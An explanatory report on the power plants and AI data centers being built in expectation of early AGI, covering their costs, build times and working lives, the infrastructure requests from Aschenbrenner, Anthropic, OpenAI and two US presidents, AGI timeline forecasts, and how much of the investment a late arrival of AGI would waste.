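# Power plants and data centers built for early AGI: what they are worth if AGI comes late

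## What is being built, how long it takes and how long it lasts

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of specialized computers that make and run artificial intelligence systems. The largest draw as much electricity as a city. Companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to build them, along with the power plants, substations and lines that feed them. Many of the people in companies and governments who ask for this construction expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people. Some writers prefer the term transformative AI, which means AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. If AGI comes years or decades later than the builders expect, the worth of the buildings and power plants will depend a good deal on how long each part lasts.

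### Power, energy and what the chips do

Companies describe a data center's size by its power capacity, the rate at which it can draw electricity, usually in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A campus that drew one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of the year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on household electricity bills. Actual use is lower because chips sit idle between jobs and equipment needs maintenance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI sites through satellite images and permits, puts average use at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, which works out to 5.3 to 7 TWh a year for a one-gigawatt campus.

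Seattle uses about 9 TWh of electricity a year, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* converts to an average draw of about 1 GW. A few AI data center buildings can draw as much because the machines inside use so much power for their size. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, sells a cabinet (a "rack") a little over two meters tall that holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as a hundred American homes. Racks in data centers that do no AI work commonly draw about 10 kilowatts.

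One site can have three different gigawatt figures, which are often confused. IT power is the most that the computers alone can draw. Facility power includes cooling and other overhead, which Epoch AI estimates add another 20 to 50 percent. The grid connection a developer requests is larger still, because it includes margins for redundancy and maintenance. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that data centers use only about half of the connection capacity they hold. In its central forecast, American data centers use 649 TWh in 2030, an average of 74 GW. At half use, that takes 148 GW of grid connections, so the same forecast can be reported as either 74 GW or 148 GW. Smith and colleagues point out that 148 GW of connections need not mean 148 GW of new power plants.

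The chips are used for training and inference. In training, they process an enormous quantity of data repeatedly, adjusting the model as they go. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent training runs for leading models at around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and adds that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run. Inference means running the finished model, either to answer a person's question or to power a program that works through a long task. A short exchange with a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds, but agents that write software use far more.

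Training keeps chips busy around the clock, while inference load varies with user demand. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030 training servers will run at 80 percent of their maximum and inference servers at 20 percent. The same data centers can do either job. They can also be built almost anywhere, because a signal takes only about 12 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a long answer takes about ten seconds to generate. Builders therefore choose sites where they can get power.

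### From cleared land to a running campus

One campus of about a gigawatt, in Abilene, Texas, is part of Stargate, a $500 billion program of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, built the site. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates each stage, with some dates taken from company statements and others estimated from satellite images. Land clearing for the first two buildings on the 875-acre site began around the end of May 2024.

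A 200-megawatt (MW; 1,000 MW is one gigawatt, or GW) substation, built in 2022 and enlarged in 2024, could power the first two buildings. The rest needed a second substation of 1 GW. The developers were also building a gas plant next to the second building, with five turbines in place by September 2025 and five more under construction. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), at least three of Stargate's seven American sites rely on their own gas plants because the wait for a grid connection is so long. Data centers also keep backup generators, typically diesel. The plans for one site that serves the AI company Anthropic include 238.

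Air cannot remove heat fast enough from racks this dense, so a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which large chillers outside the building cool. Epoch AI's analysts estimate a site's power from the chillers they see in satellite images.

Oracle began delivering racks of chips, which came last, in June 2025. The first building was running by late September, sixteen months after the site clearing. The second followed in December, two more around May 2026, and another two by September. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around November 1, 2026. By that estimate, the eight buildings took twenty-nine months. They cost $31.2 billion and have 824 MW of IT power, with a planned facility power of 1.2 GW.

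Abilene was not built especially quickly. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the third and fourth buildings were still offline in June 2026, a little later than Epoch AI's estimate and three months after the date in the building permits. Amazon started building a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, around the same time as Abilene, and it passed 1 GW in March 2026, according to Cleanview's analysis. Across the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, partly based on projections.

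### What the parts cost

Chips account for most of the cost of building a data center. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, put chips at 60 to 70 percent of the capital cost and power generation at about 7 percent. Epoch AI's figures from November 2025 are similar, at $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $30 billion (68 percent) pays for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else.

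The share looks about the same for Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate from the manufacturer Foxconn of 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. The racks come to $32.4 billion, 69 percent of the total.

The best breakdown of the remainder comes from the research firm Bernstein, reported in Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Mechanical and electrical systems make up nearly a third of all spending. Generators and turbines account for about 6 percent of the total, transformers for 5 percent, and cooling and uninterruptible power supplies for about 4 percent each.

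The yearly cost of a data center also depends far more on how long the computing hardware lasts than on electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt center on grid power, owned by one of the largest cloud companies (the "hyperscalers", such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta), costs $8.5 billion a year when the purchase price is spread over the life of the equipment. Electricity makes up only about $0.6 billion of that, calculated from the model's inputs of 71 percent utilization, 14 percent overhead and 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

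Builders are in a hurry because of these proportions. If $30 billion of chips are written off evenly over five years, they lose $500 million in value a month, whether or not they have electricity. Patel and Dean think a developer might gladly pay double for generation, 14 percent of the total cost instead of 7, to have it on time.

### Lead times and working lives

| Part | Time to build or connect | Working life |
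|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 3 to 5 months to install and start | 3 to 7 years |
| Building | 16 months for the first one at Abilene | 12 to 20 years |
| Substation | About 2 years at Abilene; longer if transformers are late | 30 to 40 years or more |
| Gas plant | Under 2 years on site at Abilene; over 5 years in the queue to join the grid | 30 to 40 years |
| High-voltage line | Around 10 years | 40 years or more |
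| Nuclear reactor | 15 years for the latest US pair | 40 years on the first license, renewable |

The installation time for chips combines Abilene's three months with the 150 days that Epoch AI normally allows between a finished roof and a running building. Estimates of the chips' working life differ. Patel and Dean write them off after three years, Smith and colleagues assume five, and Epoch AI's model extends to seven. The 12 to 20 years for the building is Patel and Dean's depreciation period, and for power infrastructure they say only "decades". The longer spans in the table are common planning periods for American utilities. The ten years for a high-voltage line is also a rule of thumb, and much of that time goes to routing and permits.

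*The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, reports that new power projects waited a median of more than five years for a grid connection in 2023. Transformers and gas turbines were also increasingly on multi-year backorder. Turbine makers have been slow to add factories, which Patel and Dean trace to the early 2000s, when the manufacturers expanded for a surge in electricity demand that then collapsed. The reactor figure is based on a single project, Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia. *AI datacenters now demand 5 gigawatt power* reports that the units were planned to take seven to eight years and cost $14 billion, but took fifteen years and cost $35 billion, for 2.2 GW of capacity.

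Items further down the table take longer to build and last longer. A transmission line that lasts forty years will be in use for as long as eight successive sets of chips that last five years each, and the utility has to commit to it before anyone has designed most of those chips. Gas turbines fit this pattern least well, because they may run for thirty years, but a company that can get them can have them running within months. The AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI) did this when it brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days.

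### The present scale

In 2025 Patel and Dean put American capital spending on AI at $400 billion a year. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reports that the largest technology companies had spent over $1 trillion in all by the end of July 2026, with another $745 billion expected for 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page summarizes a count that puts investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share.

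Commitments for later years are even larger. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's October tally for Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The tally consists of $1.3 trillion in future leases, some running for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders. The total is rough because the companies report these figures differently and part of the money is not for data centers.

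Epoch AI's database covers 99 AI data centers with 15.7 GW of IT power in operation, or 20.4 GW including cooling and overhead. By comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at 11 GW. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 MW of IT power, and the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The database is incomplete. In September 2026, when it had 86 sites, it covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

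Announced capacity is harder to add up, because companies build in stages and change their plans. Stargate's seven American sites had over 9 GW planned in April 2026, most of it due by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* entry lists one of them at a planned 1.4 GW of IT power for $53 billion. In Arizona, SpaceX has asked for up to 6 GW for a single campus and cites $3.6 billion of grid upgrades, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). Six gigawatts is more than a tenth of California's record peak demand of 52 GW. But OpenAI dropped a plan to enlarge Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took up 900 MW next door. Ostrovsky calculates that American AI data centers could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend holds, compared with peak demand of 745 GW for the whole country in 2024.

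Data centers, including those that do no AI work, used 192 TWh in the United States in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity, by Smith and colleagues' estimate. AI alone accounted for a few percent by mid-2026, according to Ostrovsky. Worldwide, data centers use about 1.5 percent of electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* (2026). Smith and colleagues project that the American share will reach 11.8 percent in 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. Their forecast extends present trends and leaves out technical breakthroughs, market reversals and power shortages. If chips last four years instead of five, projected consumption in 2030 is 9 percent lower, because fewer old machines are still running.

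## Requests for power and data centers tied to an early date for AGI

A request for infrastructure is date-dependent if its size or deadline would change if its author expected AGI in the 2040s. One way to check is to rewrite the request as if its author expected AGI in 2045 and see which lines have to change. Usually only some do, because most people who ask for power plants and data centers cite the rivalry with China, customers already waiting for more computing, and a grid that is old and too small, as well as the date of AGI.

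A delay to AGI would weaken some of these reasons more than others. The United States would have to replace aging plants and lines with or without AI. Customers pay for AI that falls short of AGI, and if their demand lasts, it can justify a data center whenever AGI arrives. The rivalry with China is harder to classify. A government may want to match Chinese construction for industrial and military reasons, but much of the urgency comes from a belief that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage, so someone who expects AGI in 2045 has less reason to catch up with China by 2028.

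### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential timetable in June 2024 in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that the computing used for the largest training runs was growing about threefold a year. If that continued, the largest cluster (a group of chips connected so that they can train one model) would draw 1 GW around 2026, 10 GW around 2028 and 100 GW around 2030. The 2030 cluster would use more than a fifth of American electricity production and cost over $1 trillion. He expected world investment in AI to rise from about $150 billion in 2024 to $8 trillion in 2030, when AI worldwide would need as much electricity as the United States now produces. He called all of this a rough calculation.

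Aschenbrenner wanted the American government to make it possible to build such clusters in the United States. He asked for exemptions from federal environmental review, faster approval of transmission lines, federal action to override utility regulation and open up land, and a willingness to burn natural gas despite climate commitments. His main reason was security. He thought companies might train AGI on the clusters they were then planning, and he feared that Middle Eastern governments offering abundant power could steal the models or seize the buildings.

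His figures for 2026 have proved largely accurate. The late 2026 results in the table below come from Epoch AI's database, except those for investment, which come from Morales.

| | Forecast for about 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the largest cluster | 1 GW | 1.25 GW of IT power at Colossus 2 |
| Cost of a cluster that size | Tens of billions of dollars | $31.2 billion for 824 MW at Abilene |
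| Yearly investment in AI worldwide | $500 billion | $745 billion expected from the largest technology companies |
| Electricity for AI worldwide, as a share of US production | 5 percent | At least 2.5 to 3.4 percent |

The last figure is a minimum, calculated from the 20.4 GW in Epoch AI's database assuming 60 to 80 percent use. The database covered less than half of the world's AI computing in September, so the true share is probably near 5 percent or higher. The cluster sizes are less comparable than they appear, because Aschenbrenner meant a cluster for training a single model, while the owner of a site as large as Colossus 2 can divide its chips among several jobs.

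The later rows of his forecast look too early. They require the largest cluster to grow tenfold every two years, or double about every seven months, but the record for a single site has been doubling every ten months. If that pace continues from Colossus 2, the largest site will reach 10 GW around the middle of 2029 and 100 GW early in 2032.

He also underestimated what a gigawatt would cost. His forecast implies about $50 billion per gigawatt in 2022 and only $10 billion in 2030, because he assumed that a dollar would buy about 35 percent more computing each year but that each unit of computing would keep using the same power. Newer chips use less power per calculation as well as costing less per calculation, so the price of a gigawatt has fallen very little. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, a 100 GW cluster would cost $4.4 trillion, and $1 trillion would buy about 23 GW.

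Even if AGI arrives in 2045, Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 needs no change. He thought that products short of AGI could earn a large technology company $100 billion a year, and that this revenue would persuade companies to pay for still larger clusters. Beyond that level, his argument relied on AGI. He argued that the trillion-dollar cluster he forecast for 2030 would pay for itself if AI workers could take over even a fraction of office work, for which employers worldwide pay tens of trillions of dollars a year. Without such workers, the cluster has no obvious buyer, though he suggested that a government might pay for it on security grounds.

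A later date for AGI does not necessarily mean a smaller cluster. Aschenbrenner remarks in passing that AGI will probably need a cluster of only about $100 billion, or less. The trillion-dollar cluster might be for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or for AGI "if AGI is harder than expected". AGI could come late because it takes more computing than people assumed, in which case its builders would ask for more power. It could also come late because researchers lack a necessary idea. A bigger cluster would then bring AGI no closer, and the case for 100 GW would depend on somebody first having the idea.

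A later date for AGI changes the security argument more clearly. If AGI comes in 2045, owners would have replaced the chips in the 2028 clusters several times by then, and a foreign government that seized a cluster in the meantime would not get AGI. Aschenbrenner also complained that permits and reviews can take a decade or more, which he thought was too long for the country to wait. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 can accept that wait, at least as far as AGI is concerned.

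### Anthropic's 50 gigawatts

Anthropic has come closest to putting a request for power and a date for AGI in the same document. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) responded to a White House call for advice on a national AI plan by saying that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its website was firmer, saying that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In the submission, Anthropic also projected that training one leading model would take about 5 GW by 2027, and asked for a national target of 50 GW of additional power for AI by the same year.

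Four months later, Anthropic had moved both power dates back by a year. *Build AI in America* (2025) estimates that the American AI industry will need at least 50 GW by 2028, and that a single training run will need a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. The July report gives no date for powerful AI, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had changed its mind about AGI or only about construction. Construction alone could explain the shift, because Anthropic calculated that a data center could take two years to build, so one opening in 2028 would need its approvals by 2026.

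The sizes look more attainable than Aschenbrenner's. If growth continues at its recent pace, the largest site will reach about 2.9 GW at the end of 2027 and 6.6 GW at the end of 2028.

Anthropic arrived at 50 GW by comparing outside forecasts for 2028, including 56 GW for AI in the United States from the research firm SemiAnalysis and 117 GW worldwide from the think tank RAND. It also made its own estimate, in which a handful of companies each need about 5 GW to train their best model, for a total of 20 to 25 GW. Anthropic expected everyday use to take at least as much again. The calculation doesn't use a date for AGI, so someone who expects AGI in 2045 but accepts the trends would arrive at the same total.

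But the date still affects the request, because the trends depend on what investors have been willing to spend. Some of them are spending because they expect AGI soon. If they came to expect it in 2045, they might stop, and the extrapolation would fail.

If powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or early 2027, most of the 50 GW would come too late to help create it, and would instead run the finished systems and train their successors. If AGI arrives in 2045, the same capacity has to pay for itself through sales to ordinary customers. The half meant for everyday use keeps its value if those customers come. The half meant for training is riskier, because a company will build a 5 GW site to train one model only if it expects the better model to bring in enough extra sales, or expects it to be AGI.

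Most of *Build AI in America* lists ways to build faster with powers the president already has. Anthropic suggested leasing military and Energy Department land, where state and local zoning does not apply, and reviewing the environmental effects of data centers once in advance instead of separately at each site. It wanted the Energy Department to partner with transmission developers so that short lines could avoid lengthy state approvals. It also wanted utilities to connect new power sources in two to three years instead of four to six. As a last resort, the president could order utilities to connect AI sites under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government put defense needs ahead of other customers' needs.

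Expecting AGI in 2045 would change the priorities on this list but remove few items from it. The emergency powers would be unnecessary, because a four-to-six-year wait for a grid connection does not threaten a goal twenty years away. Anthropic set aside new nuclear plants as impractical for 2028 and judged that federal transmission corridors, which require long studies, were unlikely to help by then. Both would move to the top of the list, since they could be finished by 2045. The proposals to merge duplicate reviews of geothermal plants, train electricians and build at least 2,000 miles of transmission line a year would stay as they are. The United States needs more high-voltage line whatever happens with AI. It built only 55 miles in 2023, compared with an average of 1,700 a year from 2010 to 2014.

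Anthropic also noted that makers of transformers and circuit breakers hesitate to expand because they fear that AI's demand for power might weaken. It proposed that the government guarantee their loans and promise to buy equipment such as transformers and gas turbines whenever prices fell below a set level. These promises would reassure manufacturers now, but would cost the government most if demand did fall.

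### OpenAI's 100 gigawatts a year

OpenAI has asked for more power than Anthropic and relied much less on AGI to make its case. In an infrastructure blueprint from November 2024, OpenAI (2024) promised jobs, economic growth and a modernized grid. Its successor, OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), begins with China, which added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, equal to a third of total US capacity. China also had 33 nuclear reactors under construction, while the United States had none. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, that the number of messages was doubling every eight months, and that the Energy Department estimated the United States would have to double its transmission capacity by 2050. The blueprint contains no date for AGI.

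OpenAI wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to give AI builders priority for gas turbines, transformers and other scarce equipment. It also asked for faster permits, federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips, and federal loans for fusion, geothermal and advanced nuclear projects.

In an October 2025 letter to the White House, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year, about twice the 51 GW the United States added in 2024. He proposed tax credits, grants and loans for manufacturers, a national reserve of copper and other materials, and quicker grid connections for large customers that agree to cut their use when the grid is under strain. The letter mentions China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and names AGI only in describing OpenAI's mission. OpenAI's *Seizing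 the AI opportunity* (2025), a post published the same day, cites the company's growth from 400 million weekly users to over 800 million in seven months.

A hundred gigawatts a year is far more than AI would need under any forecast described so far, except in the last rows of Aschenbrenner's. Five years at that rate would add 500 GW of capacity, while Smith and colleagues expect all American data centers to draw an average of 74 GW in 2030. These figures aren't directly comparable because plants don't always run at capacity, and a solar farm averages only about a quarter of its own. Even so, much of the new power would have to go to other customers or replace old plants, and Lehane presents the target as covering both uses.

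China built the 429 GW for its whole economy, and most of it was solar and wind power. The total shows that China can build quickly, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much electricity Chinese AI companies will have.

Someone who expects AGI in 2045 could sign Lehane's letter almost unchanged, because its points about China, existing users and the grid would still apply. Some requests in the September blueprint would be weaker with a late date. Priority for turbines is worth most to a buyer who cannot wait in the queue. Loans for chips have to be repaid within the chips' short working life, so the guarantees would depend on sales to customers in the next few years. The money for fusion, however, is better suited to a late date.

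This reading covers only OpenAI's written reasons. A company may leave out its main reason, particularly if officials respond more readily to arguments about jobs and China than to forecasts about AGI. OpenAI's commitment to build 10 GW through Stargate could depend on an early date for AGI that the letter never gives.

### Two presidential orders and what came of them

President Biden's order of January 14, 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, set a tight schedule but no target in gigawatts. The Defense and Energy Departments were each to look for at least three federal sites by the end of February and announce developers by the end of June. The leases were to include goals of starting construction by January 1, 2026 and reaching full operation by December 31, 2027. Each data center had to be able to train models at about the state of the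 art. Developers had to pay all costs, buy enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, and submit a plan for decommissioning what they built.

Biden justified the haste by saying that competitors were already racing to lead in AI. If AGI arrived in 2045, the two construction dates and the emphasis on training the most advanced models would lose much of their purpose. The rules on cost and clean power would still make sense. The decommissioning plan would matter more, because the government would be more likely to end up with an unwanted data center on its land.

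President Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025 and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The new order has no capacity target or completion date. It covers data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand and other projects whose sponsors commit at least $500 million. It offers them loans, grants, tax incentives, purchase agreements, shorter reviews and access to federal land. It drops the clean power requirement and makes equipment for gas and coal plants eligible for support.

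The permitting order put into effect part of America's AI Action Plan, which the White House issued the same day. According to Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan treats AI infrastructure as central to economic and national security policy. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers* describes both documents as directing agencies to write environmental reviews and permits tailored to data centers. Anthropic noted in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations matched its March submission to the White House. That submission also gave a date for powerful AI, but the order would need no rewriting if powerful AI arrived in 2045. It tells the agencies that protect endangered species to consider ten years of construction at once.

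The search for federal sites outlasted Biden's order. The Department of Energy identified 16 possible locations in April 2025 and in July chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reports that in September officials invited proposals for every chosen site except Paducah. By January 1, 2026, when Biden had wanted construction to start, the department had not announced a developer for Oak Ridge, Paducah or Savannah River.

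Progress since then has been uneven. In July 2026 the NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, though this was not a final award (NNSA, 2026). The plan is for a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of generation on site, from gas at first and nuclear power later. At Oak Ridge the department turned down the proposals it had received, at least for now. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department wanted to concentrate on Paducah and on Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio. The two counties around Oak Ridge were also introducing two-year bans on data centers, though these do not apply in the city itself.

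Paducah is the larger of the two projects announced that July. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the investment firm Brookfield will develop a 1.8 GW campus there, and the power company NextEra Energy plans 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. Private investors are to pay the full cost of more than $100 billion, about as much as Aschenbrenner thought a cluster for AGI would need. Kentucky's regulators still had to approve the power agreement. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) connects the project to the administration's goal of surpassing China in AI.

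The department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, more than three years after the deadline in Biden's order and later than any of the dates by which Aschenbrenner and Anthropic wanted their power. If AGI has not come by then, the campus will open with only ordinary customers, and its gas plants will be able to sell the regional grid any power the campus does not use.

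## What it means for AGI to arrive late

People call AGI late when any of three delays occurs, and each costs different people money. The AI may take longer to develop, it may exist but have few paying customers so far, or a campus such as Paducah may open late even if AGI comes when the campus's builders expect.

### Three delays and who pays for them

Suppose that in 2026 an AI company expects AGI at the start of 2028 and signs a contract to rent a one-gigawatt data center for five years from that date. A developer borrows the money to put up the building and buy the chips.

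If AGI comes late, say in 2035, the site opens on time but there is too little demand for it. The AI company uses part of it to serve ordinary customers, but the revenue doesn't cover the rent, and the company defaults. The developer will struggle to find another tenant, because rival AI companies also rented space expecting early AGI and have some unused. The developer and its lenders take most of the loss.

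If AGI comes in 2028 but revenue comes late, perhaps because employers need three years to reorganize their work, the AI company is the party most likely to fail, because it owes the full rent from the first month. The developer is safer, since a larger company with cash would want a site that can run AGI and could take over the lease.

If the buildings and power come late, the AI company has AGI but too few chips to meet demand, and some customers go to rivals. Its contract with the developer may let it cancel, and the developer would then be paying interest on a half-built site and perhaps on idle chips.

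These delays can add up. If AGI comes two years late and revenue follows two years after that, the extra capacity sits idle for four years. Delays can also offset each other. If AGI is late, a site that opens three years behind schedule may cost its owner less than one that opens on time, as long as the owner has not yet bought the chips.

### Forecasts as of December 2026

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

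Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. Their new extrapolations have the superhuman researcher arriving between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

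Forecasts like these change faster than anyone can build data centers or power plants. The first building at Abilene, for example, took sixteen months. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little further change in August. The most optimistic of them then gave even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029, but three months later all of them thought 2027 likely.

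A panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers their survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor. The forecasters predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

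The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians to account for the one-in-five chance that AGI does not arrive this century gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and a 40 percent chance by 2050.

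So 2027 and 2050 are dates for different events. A company could automate its own AI research while lawyers, accountants and architects still did better work than any AI on the market. The panel's milestone also requires a price limit, a product on sale and agreement among several hundred people, any of which can delay it. The panel also had to allow for regulation, wars and deliberate pauses, while the AI Futures Project did not account for a deliberate slowdown.

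The gap reflects a disagreement about how fast AI is improving, as well as different definitions. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would be at least as capable as the panel requires. Lifland and colleagues think such AI is about as likely as not to arrive before 2028, but the panel's median expert would have put it decades later.

Recent experience favors the earlier dates. In May 2026 the panel's experts expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.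 But a good forecasting record over 18 months is weak evidence about the 2040s, when progress may face new obstacles.

### Amodei's arithmetic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AGI about as early as anyone does, but he will not buy computing as if the date were certain. He explained why to Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. His hunch was that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years, and he was 90 percent sure it would exist within ten.

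Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to $10 billion in 2025. At that rate it would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centers take a year or two to build and reserve, so Amodei had to decide early in 2026 how much computing to have in late 2027. To match the trend, he would have to commit to $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, or $5 trillion in all. He said "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy if revenue then came to $800 billion instead.

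With $800 billion of revenue, Anthropic would be short by $200 billion a year. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the $1 trillion bill. Amodei also described a case in which the capability itself is late. The geniuses arrive in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, and a company that bought for the earlier date goes bankrupt.

His $800 billion example ends in bankruptcy only if growth has also slowed. At tenfold annual growth, revenue would rise from $800 billion to $1 trillion in about five weeks, and a company that close to breaking even could probably borrow enough to get through. A full year's delay is much more dangerous. Revenue would start at $100 billion and take twelve months to catch up with the bill. By then, Anthropic would have paid out about $600 billion more than it earned, which is more than the planned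 cost of the entire Stargate program.

A short delay can erase even a large profit margin. Amodei sketched a typical AI company that spends $100 billion a year on computing, uses half of that computing to serve customers and has $150 billion in revenue. The company breaks even if revenue falls a third below plan. If the plan assumes tenfold growth a year, a delay of only two months leaves revenue about a third below plan.

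Amodei was less sure about revenue than about the technology. He thought trillions of dollars might start to come in one or two years after the capability arrived, and possibly as late as five, though he doubted it would take that long. Companies have to get a new tool through legal and security checks and change how their staff work. A new drug needs trials and factories, however quickly AI designs it. In his slowest plausible case, the technology arrives in 2028 and the industry's revenue reaches trillions in 2030.

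Patel doubted that customers would be so slow. Employers pay about $50 trillion a year in wages even though hiring people is slow and risky, and an AI that could do the same work could read all of a company's files in minutes. If customers hold back, Patel suspected, the AI can't yet do the job. Amodei replied that large companies take months longer than startups to adopt Anthropic's coding tool, though it is just as easy for them to install. His example shows that adoption can lag behind capability by months, but five years is much longer. If AI companies announce AGI and customers still haven't come after five years, Patel's explanation will look better, which would mean that the delay was in capability rather than adoption.

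Amodei said that because of this uncertainty, Anthropic buys enough computing to support hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue rather than trillions. He suspected that some competitors had not done the same calculations.

### How much of the money a delay wastes

A simple model gives a rough idea of what a delay costs once the money has been spent. Suppose someone builds a data center expecting AGI on a certain date, and AGI comes *d* years after that date. If a part of the site loses its value evenly over a working life of *L* years, the delay wastes *d*/*L* of its value, or all of it if *d* is greater than *L*.

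For a typical AI data center, take 65 percent of the cost as chips that last 4 years, 28 percent as buildings and equipment that last 15, and 7 percent as power generation that lasts 30. The wasted share of the total is then:

0.65 × min(1, *d*/4) + 0.28 × min(1, *d*/15) + 0.07 × min(1, *d*/30)

A three-year delay uses up three quarters of the chips' life, a fifth of the buildings' and a tenth of the power plant's. That wastes about 55 percent of the outlay, or $24 billion of the $44 billion that Epoch AI says each gigawatt costs. A fifteen-year delay wastes about 96 percent.

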